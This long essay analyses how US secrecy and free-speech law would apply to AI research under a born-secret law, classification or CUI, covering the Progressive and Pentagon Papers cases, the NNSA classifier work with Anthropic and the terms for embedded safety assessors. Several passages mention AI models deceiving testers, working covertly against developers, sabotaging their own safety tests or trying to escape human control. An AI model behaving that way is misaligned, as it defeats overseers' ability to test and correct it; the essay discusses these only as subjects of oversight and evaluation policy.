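In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, commissioned Howard Morland to write about the secrecy surrounding nuclear weapons. Morland was a freelance writer who had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. He spent about six months touring weapons plants and interviewing government employees, with the Energy Department's permission but without a clearance, and worked out how a hydrogen bomb works. In February 1979 the magazine sent his article to the department and asked it to check the technical details. Officials concluded that a significant part was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors decided to publish the article unchanged, and the government sued.

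Judge Robert Warren heard *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. The government admitted that some of the facts in Morland's article were public, but argued that the danger lay in explaining concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another." Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, swore that the article described the essential design of thermonuclear weapons and that the public literature did not. For the magazine, Theodore Postol of Argonne National Laboratory swore that any competent physicist could work out the same things from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller. Warren relied on written statements, so neither side could cross-examine the other's experts.

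He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building such a bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country move faster by sparing it "blind alleys." He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s who left a basic feature of the chain reaction out of an equation, an omission that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

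Warren then reasoned that if he wrongly silenced the magazine, he would seriously infringe its rights but a later court could correct him, whereas wrongly letting it publish might lead to nuclear war. He called this a "disparity of risk" and offered the parties ten days of mediation. When they did not agree to mediate, he issued a preliminary injunction, the first of its kind in the country's history as far as he knew.

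The injunction lasted about six months. During that time a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report containing detailed weapon designs on the shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government said it had declassified the report by mistake, and Warren refused to lift the ban. Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected nuclear information as a hobby, wrote a letter to a senator setting out what he had deduced from public sources. A Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed it on September 16. The government dropped its case as moot, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November.

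As a result, no appeals court ever reviewed the ruling. A district judge's decision does not bind any other judge, and this one was a preliminary order based on untested evidence. Mark and Scher point out that the government rarely brings such cases, partly because a trial can expose more secrets. Ben-Ami Kadish, arrested in 2008, had passed about 150 documents, including Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, to a contact working for Israel. Prosecutors charged him with espionage rather than under the Atomic Energy Act.

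### What the Supreme Court requires

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before publication. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A Minnesota law let judges shut down any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper, and a county attorney had used it against a Minneapolis weekly that accused officials of tolerating gangsters. The Court struck the law down, holding that officials could sue for libel after publication but could not silence the paper in advance. It also listed some narrow exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

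Forty years later the Nixon administration tried to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against it 6–3 in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). In a joint opinion of a few paragraphs, the Court held only that the government had not met its heavy burden. Lawyers now use the test from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion, which only Justice Byron White joined. Stewart believed that publishing some of the documents would harm the country, but he voted for the newspapers because he could not say that disclosure would "surely" cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people."

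Other justices in the majority set different limits. Hugo Black and William Douglas would have allowed no such injunctions against the press. William Brennan ruled out any based on "surmise or conjecture," but left open whether the government could suppress information that would set off a nuclear holocaust. White's opinion matters most for a future AI law. He ruled against the government "at least in the absence of express and appropriately limited congressional authorization," and warned that the newspapers might still face prosecution after they published.

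Warren thought his case differed from the Pentagon Papers case because those papers were historical, their publication threatened little more than embarrassment, and no statute authorized the injunction the government wanted. The Atomic Energy Act did authorize one in his case, which he called the most vital difference. The weakest part of his ruling is his finding that the article met Stewart's test of "direct, immediate and irreparable damage." The Secretary of Defense had sworn only that publication would substantially increase the risk that more countries would get the bomb. Warren found that the test was met by treating a faster foreign weapons program as the damage itself, which Brennan would probably have called conjecture.

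### Is AI research protected speech?

Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably protects research papers and training algorithms, though probably not model weights. They conclude that a law classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, because it would ban publication, and that the government would need hard evidence of harm to defend it. When they wrote in September 2025, they thought no such evidence existed.

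The First Amendment argument is strongest for papers, because scientists write them to tell other people things and courts have long protected academic freedom. When *The Progressive* appealed, government lawyers argued that the First Amendment doesn't protect "technical data," but the case ended before the appeals court could rule. Mark and Scher think a company's research might receive less protection than a university's. That seems doubtful for a published paper, since the First Amendment protects newspapers, which are also companies. Courts give less protection to advertising because it proposes a sale, and a paper on training methods does not.

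Algorithms are harder because a program both explains a method and carries it out. Three appeals courts dealt with this problem in encryption cases.

In June 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, submitted an encryption program called Snuffle to the State Department, along with papers explaining it. The government treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes, so he needed a license to post it online. He sued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a district judge ruled for him in 1997 and barred the government from enforcing the rules against anyone who wanted to use, discuss or publish the program, though she suspended the order during the appeal. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with her in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), holding that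 the rules amounted to a system of licensing before publication. By then encryption fell under the Commerce Department's export regulations, which the department also used against two Anthropic models in June 2026. According to Internet Library, a site about internet law, Judge Myron Bright joined the majority because source code can be "communication between computer programmers," although he saw merit in the dissent.

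The *Bernstein* ruling has less authority than its fame suggests because the opinion was withdrawn later in 1999, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Mark and Scher mistakenly say the government withdrew the case. The court had agreed to rehear the case before more judges, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a firmer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

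The government would prefer courts to follow *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting the program, because the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

These cases suggest that the government would have a better chance of restricting working training code than a paper describing the same method in English. But restricting only the code would do little to keep the method secret, because a good engineer, or now an AI coding agent, can often turn a clear description into a working program. The law would have to cover the description too, and then the government could no longer say that it was only regulating a tool.

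### Are the weights speech too?

Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, because nobody discusses a model's trillions of numbers one by one and the numbers control what a computer does. They read *Bernstein* as declining to protect object code. But the Ninth Circuit ruled on source code, so one can at most guess from its opinion how it would treat anything else.

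The opposing view has some support. In *Corley* the Second Circuit remarked that a novel written in ones and zeros would be as protected as one in English. Developers also choose a model's training text, tone and values with some care, roughly as an editor shapes a magazine, and the model exists to produce language. Mark and Scher acknowledge the argument that function and expression may be inseparable in such a system. They also think the First Amendment protects what people write with a model's help, since readers have a right to receive it.

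Still, the comparison to a novel works only partly. Someone wrote the novel before converting it into ones and zeros, but training produces weights that no one wrote or could have written. The best argument for protecting weights is that scientists publish them so that other scientists can study them, and the court in *Junger* protected code for much the same reason. Mark and Scher's conclusion depends on researchers being mostly unable to understand a model's insides, so it would weaken if researchers learned to read them.

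A court would probably not have to decide whether model weights are expressive. It could assume that they partly are, find that the government is regulating what they do rather than what they express, and uphold a reasonable restriction, as the Second Circuit did with the DVD decryption program. Weights are therefore the easiest part of AI work to restrict under a secrecy law.

### Classifying, prosecuting and suing

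An AI secrecy law would face Stewart's test when officials asked a court to stop publication. Classification does not by itself restrain a newspaper. The Pentagon Papers were already classified when *The New York Times* got them, and as Mark and Scher explain, the restraint came when the government asked a court to stop publication.

Congress might try to avoid the test for prior restraints by authorizing prosecution after publication but not injunctions. White's warning to the newspapers shows that a justice can oppose an injunction and still allow prosecution. But the law would still punish people for what they write about a particular subject, so it would face strict scrutiny, meaning courts would uphold it only if it were narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. A criminal law must also tell people what it forbids. Warren found the Atomic Energy Act clear enough for Morland, whose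 article claimed in its title to contain the secret of the hydrogen bomb. An AI law could rarely be that clear to students who have tested a method only on a small model.

The duty to submit papers before publication, which some drafters would prefer, is what the Ninth Circuit objected to in *Bernstein*.

A national project could avoid most of these problems with its own staff by having them agree to submit their writing for review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to do so, although the government conceded that his book contained nothing classified. The constitutional difficulty mainly concerns people who have not signed such an agreement.

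### Does the evidence of 2026 meet the test?

Mark and Scher wrote that the government had direct evidence of what nuclear bombs could do, but that AI had not yet demonstrated destruction of any kind. A court in late 2026 would have much more evidence to consider. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run, with safeguards off and no active defenders. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into real servers at Hugging Face. Anthropic and OpenAI have also found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet.

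A judge could no longer call the danger speculative. But this evidence is about how models behave, and the government would have to show that a particular publication would cause harm. Suppose it wanted to suppress a paper on training a frontier model with a tenth of the usual computing power. A reader would have to obtain the computers, train a model, leave out the safeguards and attack something before anyone was harmed. Each step is plausible, but Justice Stewart required that damage "surely" follow from publication.

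Warren's reasoning would help the government more. He asked only whether the article would help another country avoid some failed approaches, and a paper like this obviously would. Courts that followed him could suppress a great deal of AI research, and much of chemistry and biology too. That is a reason to expect courts to confine his ruling to nuclear weapons, where he could say that a single error might end human life.

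Details of how to break widely used cryptography are much closer to the sailing dates in *Near*. A reader with a working attack might need only a computer, the damage could begin the same day, and nobody can make stolen messages private again. The need for secrecy would also end once banks and governments had replaced the weak systems. The publisher's lawyer would quote the companies' joint statement that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat. The government could answer that the companies made that statement while keeping their methods secret. A court would probably grant a short, narrow injunction here, though judges could well differ.

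Even that order might not work. Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses independently, so someone else may find them too. White doubted that injunctions could do much once many people had the Pentagon Papers, and Hansen's letter made the *Progressive* injunction pointless.

A lawsuit can also give the secret away. In 1979 scientists at Argonne complained to a senator that the government's sworn statements had confirmed that Morland's design was essentially correct. The problem would be worse for AI because so many training ideas fail at full scale. A government that sued over a paper would show foreign laboratories which idea was worth paying to test.

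The government would have the most difficulty suppressing a finding that a certain kind of training makes models deceive their testers. The harm from publishing it is remote, and publication would help other laboratories avoid the same fault. Warren saw no reason why the public needed technical details of the hydrogen bomb to debate nuclear policy. In AI policy, the debate is often about the technical details themselves, because lawmakers are deciding which training methods and how much computing power to regulate. A judge could therefore accept Warren's reasoning and still rule for the researcher.

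The government would cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) in reply. An American group wanted to teach two organizations on the official terrorist list, the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Tamil Tigers, how to use law to settle disputes peacefully. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on this teaching without requiring the government to prove that either organization was planning an imminent attack on the United States. Mark and Scher take this to mean that future and uncertain harms can justify some limits on speech. But the case concerned help given directly to listed groups, and the Court stressed that Americans remained free to speak independently about them. It would therefore support a law against tutoring a foreign weapons laboratory, but gives much less support to a law against posting a paper publicly.

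### Who would have the power?

An agency would need authority from Congress before any of these questions arose. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress when an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject an Environmental Protection Agency plan that would have pushed power companies away from coal, because the Clean Air Act did not clearly allow the agency to reorganize the energy market. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended judicial deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

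If the Energy Department announced that efficient training methods were "data concerning" the use of atomic weapons, on the grounds that weapons designers use AI, judges would now decide for themselves what those words mean. They may still give weight to an agency's view if it is careful, well reasoned and consistent over time, but a new reading of a 1954 law would lack that consistency. The government could argue that courts should defer more when national security is at stake, as they often have.

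The Defense Production Act of 1950 is another possible source of power. President Biden relied on it in his 2023 executive order on AI, which nobody had challenged in court before President Trump revoked it. Mark and Scher think it a poor basis for secrecy, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defense. The act lets the president put the government's orders first and punish hoarding of scarce materials. Weights and papers are not scarce, since anyone can copy them.

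A new statute would solve the problem of authority and answer part of Justice White's objection in the Pentagon Papers case. Mark and Scher say the statute need not list every policy, as long as it plainly gives an agency the power to classify AI research. White, however, wanted express, limited authorization based on Congress's own investigations and findings. A broad grant of power would satisfy the major questions doctrine but weaken the government's First Amendment case. Congress would do better to hold hearings, name a few kinds of dangerous information and record why each is dangerous.

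### Why licensing a release is easier to defend

Mark and Scher expect a law that required approval before a company released a model to fare better than one that classified research. If courts treat models as speech, the approval requirement would still be a prior restraint, but courts sometimes accept administrative licensing of this kind. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state film censorship board, is a main source of the conditions for accepting it. The rules must set clear standards, officials must decide promptly, the applicant must be able to go to court, and the government must justify a refusal.

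The encryption rules in *Bernstein* failed largely on these grounds, because they set no firm deadline for a decision or an appeal. The White House's testing arrangements would also do badly, because their framework is unpublished and objections are made informally. The government would say that companies take part voluntarily, but that defense does not always succeed. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that only "advised" booksellers which books were objectionable, because the booksellers had reason to fear prosecution.

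Courts have also been willing to let the government regulate software for what it does. In 2008 a federal judge in Arizona refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor. In 2015 a judge in Texas declined to block the State Department's restrictions on files for printing guns. If a court saw a licensing law in the same way, the government would need to show only an important interest and a reasonable fit between the law and that interest. Preventing AI-assisted attacks would very likely qualify as an important interest.

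The main legal risk for a licensing law is its safety tests, which mostly examine text. A rule that a model must not explain how to make a biological weapon regulates content, so a judge might apply strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher think a carefully drawn rule could survive even strict scrutiny because it targets dangerous conduct, not opinions. They contrast such a rule with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. They concede that safety training can also affect what a model says about other subjects, which would give challengers an argument.

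A licensing law is also easier to defend because it leaves people other ways to speak. A company that was denied a license could still publish papers about the model, criticize the decision and describe its training method in full. A foreign laboratory could then use that method to train a similar model that no American official had reviewed.

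## What could safety researchers see and publish under each regime?

The First Amendment most strongly protects people who have made no agreement with the government. Safety researchers are rarely in that position, because they usually have to sign an agreement with whoever controls a frontier model before they can study it closely. In a national project, those agreements would probably affect what the public learned more than the Constitution would.

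### Getting access

A researcher needs a federal agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor a clearance application. A nonprofit that wants to keep classified files in its own office needs a separate clearance for the organization, and the government first looks into its directors and foreign funding. In early 2025, the fastest 90 percent of applicants from industry waited about eight months on average for Top Secret and between four and five months for Secret. Agencies can grant interim access within weeks, but rarely to compartmented information.

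An applicant who is denied a clearance can appeal within the government but has little chance in court. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a civil service board could not review the merits of the Navy's refusal to clear a laborer at a submarine base. Judges have mostly declined to review such decisions since.

Agencies sometimes grant a foreigner with rare skills a limited access authorization, which is an exception to the citizenship rule. It goes no higher than Secret and never covers Restricted Data or intelligence compartments. A Canadian who had led a company's interpretability research for years could see part of a classified project at most. If a born secret law for AI also excluded people with this authorization, she could lose access to her own team's training methods.

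Compartments can also keep anyone from combining the evidence needed to answer a safety question. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the testing organization Apollo Research, lists questions Apollo wants to answer inside OpenAI, including whether training encourages models to undermine human control and whether models do so in the company's own daily use. The evidence for the first is in training records and for the second in usage logs, and OpenAI has agreed to let the same six people study both questions. In a compartmented project, different officials might control the two sets of records, and each would decide separately whether the team needed to know.

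### The duty to submit writing

Most people with a clearance sign a standard form that forbids them to reveal classified information but does not make them submit all their writing for review. People who enter an intelligence compartment sign another form, which requires them to submit anything that draws on the compartment or describes it. A safety researcher in a compartment would therefore need approval for a paper that did either, even if she was sure it contained no secrets.

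An author who skips prepublication review can face a heavy penalty even if the work reveals nothing secret. In 1980, the Supreme Court enforced former CIA officer Frank Snepp's promise to submit his writing for review, and he had to give the government his earnings from a book he had published without it.

Five former officials tried to overturn the prepublication review system in *Edgar v. Haines*, arguing that its rules were vague and gave reviewers too much discretion. One, the former Navy investigator Mark Fallon, had waited more than seven months for the Pentagon to review his book about the interrogation of prisoners. In 2021 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland and Virginia, ruled against them, holding that under *Snepp* such restrictions only have to be reasonable. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

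Agencies generally aim to answer within about a month, and they are supposed to remove only classified material. An author who disagrees can appeal inside the agency and then sue, but the judge will give a lot of weight to the agency's view of the harm publication would cause.

Cleared researchers can also challenge a marking they think is wrong. Executive Order 13526 encourages such challenges, and the agency has 60 days to give an initial answer. But the order excludes documents that must go through prepublication review, so a researcher who hopes to publish would do better to challenge the marking on the underlying result, months before writing the paper.

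### What nuclear officials let Anthropic publish

The closest working example of the strictest regime is Anthropic's partnership with the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). In April 2024, NNSA experts began trying to get Claude 3 Sonnet to reveal dangerous nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment. The pilot, which also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was due to run until February 2025. Firstpost noted at the time that Anthropic had not disclosed any findings.

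After a year of testing, Anthropic and NNSA began building a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones, somewhat like a spam filter. NNSA staff wrote a list of warning signs that separate weapons work from ordinary talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could read. Anthropic turned it into the classifier, which the company described in August 2025.

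Checking that the classifier worked was harder, because the NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, ran them through the classifier and sent the agency the results. The NNSA checked whether the labels were right, Anthropic made changes, and the two repeated the process.

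In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73 percent of the prompts were harmful, a far higher share than in real use. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts, so there may have been only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless prompts could plausibly flag none in a sample that small.

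The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of its real traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing current events. A second step, which reviewed flagged conversations together, cleared these conversations. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic gave no figures for real traffic, so outsiders can't calculate how often the classifier misses something in real use.

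The public learned how well a safeguard did on artificial prompts, but not what the NNSA asked Claude, what Claude answered, or how much the model, without that safeguard, could have helped someone build a weapon. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since marking an answer as correct would confirm a nuclear secret. But it might have been possible to release a broad statement, such as whether the newer model was more dangerous than the older one.

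The partnership also suggests that a regime's strictness matters less when someone writes for uncleared readers. If the NNSA had left its warning signs in a classified report, Anthropic's engineers could not have built anything from them.

### The terms for outside assessors in late 2026

Private companies also impose secrecy, including through their rules for outside safety assessors. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. By October both companies were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). They feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. A third person said the information a company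 most wants to protect is often what an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff of the evaluator METR had begun working inside the company. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo Research will look for models that work covertly against their developers. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The terms of three of these arrangements compare as follows.

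| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people, with access much like an employee's | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What the company can have removed | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
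| Other terms | Anthropic cannot veto a report | Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it formally or Apollo establishes it independently | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the assessor may say about removals | That they happened, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions, and what access OpenAI refused |

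METR is also working at OpenAI, on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The fourth assessor, the interpretability company Goodfire, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the program fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September. Safety researchers made much the same criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce had already said that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

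*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), published on the French technology site Clubic, stressed that Anthropic would have no veto. It had none, but its power to remove evidence mattered a good deal in METR's first results under these terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some of the removals were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

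METR could also publicly disagree with its host, Anthropic. After seeing a private version of the company's August risk report, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. That judgment is important, but readers who don't trust METR have no way to check it.

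OpenAI's restriction on internal models may be more serious than any removal. New dangers first appear in a company's unreleased models, and Transluce can report findings about OpenAI's only to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full text.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). A fixed period would resemble classification that ends on a set date, while an open-ended right to delay would be worse than what the president's order allows. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

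These assessors risk less than a cleared scientist. If they broke their agreements, they might lose their access or be sued, but they would probably not go to prison. Their most valuable right is to say that something is missing, and a security agency would not have to grant it.

### An evaluator wants to publish a score

Each case below assumes that the government runs a national project under a single regime. In the born secret case, Congress has passed a counterpart to the Atomic Energy Act that covers AI training methods but exempts safety data. In the classification case, a security agency runs the project in a compartment. In the CUI case, the Commerce Department runs it and classifies nothing.

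Suppose an outside evaluator asks to test the project's newest model and publish the score. The born secret law would not directly cover the score, because it is not a training method. Evaluators who only typed questions into the model might not need clearances. But good evaluators also ask how a model was trained, partly to find out whether it has already seen the test questions, and anyone who heard the answer would need a clearance. The agency could refuse by not sponsoring their applications. It would also want to check the report, and the Atomic Energy Act sets no deadline for that.

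Under the president's order, the score would probably be classified if the test was. Everyone involved would need a clearance and access to the compartment, which could take eight months or more, compared with six weeks for Transluce's pilot. After the test, the agency that classified it would decide whether to release the score. A cleared evaluator could challenge the marking, but an outsider would have to request a declassification review. The agency has a year to answer such a request, and any appeal goes to the interagency panel, which has a long backlog.

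Commerce could also turn the evaluator away, but nobody would need a clearance. The evaluator could publish once the agency and the model's developer agreed. If they refused to release an existing score, anyone could request it under the Freedom of Information Act, wait the usual 20 working days and then sue. Commerce could still withhold its own reports without classifying them, as it has since June 2026.

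### A company researcher has a new interpretability method

A company engineer on the project, who already has a clearance, develops a way to find deceptive reasoning inside a model and wants to publish it. Under the born secret law, the safety exemption probably covers the method, but she would want an official to check that her examples revealed nothing about training, because she could go to prison if they did.

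Under the president's order, the agency would decide whether a safety researcher's method was secret, either in its classification guide or within 30 days of hearing from her. Her paper would then go through prepublication review. Reviewers in another compartment might not be able to see the model the paper was about. If they refused to clear the paper, she could appeal and then sue, though few engineers would sue the agency that controls their clearance.

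She could partly get around this by repeating the experiments on a model whose weights are public and writing only about that model. But she couldn't say whether the method also worked on the secret model, which is what other laboratories would most want to know. Reviewers would still have to approve the paper, because her choice of experiments might depend on classified results.

In the CUI version, what a researcher could publish would depend on the contract. The standard Pentagon clause on unclassified information requires contractors to request approval at least ten business days before publishing, and a Commerce contract could be less strict. If the contracting officer refused, the researcher would have little recourse, because the contract is with her employer. Under any of the regimes, the employer could also refuse for its own reasons, as Xerox did with Ralph Merkle's ciphers.

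### A university researcher finds a dangerous method

A professor with no government funding discovers a training method that makes models far better at breaking into computers. Here the regimes differ most.

Under the born secret law, the method became secret when she worked it out, and she and her students would need clearances to keep working on it. She would have to send the paper to the agency, which could refuse publication entirely. If Congress copied the 30-day rule for contractors, she would have an answer within a month. Without such a rule, she might wait indefinitely. Her remedy would be a First Amendment lawsuit, which would be strong because she had signed nothing.

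Neither the president's order nor the CUI rules would stop her from publishing the method. Officials could ask her to hold back, as the NSA asked cryptographers in the 1980s, but she could still post it online immediately. She could lose that freedom in later work if she accepted government funding under a contract that let the sponsor block publication.

This freedom is risky if she is right that the method is dangerous, because under those two regimes the method's spread depends on her judgment. She may also have trouble getting good advice, because officials could receive her paper without being able to tell her what they already knew about the method.

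### An allied safety institute asks for results

If a German scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute asks the project for its test results, her access depends on what the United States has agreed to share with Britain and whether Britain will clear her. She has no American clearance and wouldn't normally get one.

Under the Atomic Energy Act, the United States can share weapons information only under a formal agreement, which Congress has 60 days of session to consider. Britain has had one since 1958. A born secret law for AI would probably require new agreements before scientists in allied countries could see any training methods, and they might have to wait years. Test results that revealed nothing about training could be shared sooner.

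The president's order is more flexible. Officials can share classified information with a foreign government that agrees to protect it, as the NSA evidently did when it briefed Britain's cyber agency on the cryptographic flaws in 2026, or refuse without giving a reason. The institute could publish nothing without American consent, and its only real remedy would be diplomatic. The Freedom of Information Act would not help, because since 2002 it has barred intelligence agencies from answering requests from foreign governments.

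Under CUI rules, an agency could share the results with a foreign safety researcher within days, unless it had marked them as not releasable to foreigners. Sharing some unpublished technical details might still require an export license.

These answers all assume the institute has to ask. Currently, it often tests American models itself, by arrangement with the companies. A national project could end that arrangement by taking control of the models from the companies.

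### An employee thinks the project is hiding a failure

An engineer believes that managers have concealed evidence that a model sabotaged its own safety tests. She wants to warn somebody.

Under the born secret law, a researcher who went to a reporter could be committing a crime if her account revealed a training method. The main federal whistleblower law protects government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but not if a statute specifically prohibits the disclosure. In 1999 Congress created a separate route for nuclear work, which protects cleared employees of the Energy Department and its contractors who take such concerns to the department's inspector general, the FBI or the responsible congressional committees. A born secret law for AI would need a similar provision, or employees could safely tell few people other than their managers.

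If the evidence is classified under the president's executive order, a researcher may not take it to the press, and her safest channel depends on where she works. A 1998 law lets intelligence agency employees and contractors report an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees.

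The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act fits an AI project poorly. It covers "urgent concerns", which must normally involve an intelligence activity, and training a general-purpose model may not be one. It also excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters", and a researcher's managers could describe a dispute about acceptable risk that way. Complaints may also not reach Congress by the legal deadline. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine urgent and credible, but the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it on legal advice, and Congress received it only after weeks of public pressure. Agencies may not revoke a clearance in retaliation for a proper report, but appeals are handled largely within the executive branch.

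Under CUI rules, a government employee could sometimes go to the press safely. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that his agency planned to take marshals off overnight flights to save money on hotels. The agency later fired him for revealing sensitive unclassified information. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the whistleblower law could protect him, because a regulation rather than a statute had prohibited the disclosure. That protection would not cover company trade secrets, which a criminal statute forbids federal employees to reveal.

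However, most of a project's staff would probably work for contractors. The law covering them protects disclosures to Congress, inspectors general, certain other officials and their own managers, but not to journalists. It does not cover intelligence agency contractors. An inspector general normally has 180 days to investigate a retaliation complaint, and an employee who gets no relief within 210 days can sue.

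Embedded assessors could give employees someone else to raise concerns with. Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to speak directly to staff and to report incidents. But under its terms at OpenAI, Apollo Research can't report what an employee tells it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo finds other evidence. If OpenAI declined to confirm something, Apollo could at least say so.

### The five cases compared

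| Who wants what | Born secret law for AI | Classification by presidential order | CUI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator: publish a score | Possible after a check; clearance for anyone who learns about training; no deadline | Only if the classifying agency agrees; clearances take about eight months; slow appeals | Possible by agreement, with no clearance; information request and lawsuit if officials refuse |
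| Company researcher: publish an interpretability method | Probably allowed after review; risk of prison for a wrong guess | Review usually aims for about a month; weak appeal to a court | The contract and the employer decide; as little as ten business days |
| University researcher: publish a dangerous method | Forbidden unless the agency agrees; strong constitutional challenge | Free to publish at once | Free to publish at once |
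| Allied scientist: see results | Training methods only under a formal agreement between governments | Officials may share or refuse; no legal remedy | Officials may share within days, subject to export rules |
| Employee: report a hidden failure | Safe channels only if Congress creates them | Inspector general, then Congress, in about three weeks if officials comply | Government staff may sometimes go to the press; contractors' staff may not |

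### Who could repeat the work?

Scientists usually check a surprising result by having another team repeat the experiment. For AI, that team needs the same model, questions and settings. Under either of the stricter regimes, it might also need clearances and access to the same compartment. Los Alamos and Livermore do something similar when they review each other's nuclear weapons, but both are large laboratories that the government has funded for decades, and a small university group would not get the same chance.

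Replication matters more when the methods are new. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them. Replication is already limited without any government secrecy. Outsiders cannot rerun the NNSA's tests of Claude, and only Anthropic and METR can examine the evidence that Anthropic removed.

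The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* expects that in a secret project only a few dozen people would judge whether the newest systems could be trusted. It suggests that companies instead give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model they use internally, without releasing the weights. A CUI project could do this if its agency wanted to. A classified project would have to get security clearances for all of these researchers, many of whom are foreign academics excluded by the rules.

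## Does secrecy make AI development safer?

A secret project would keep most outside researchers away from its models. That might still be justified if secrecy made development safer. People who think it does mostly argue that secrecy would provide more time.

### Time to be careful

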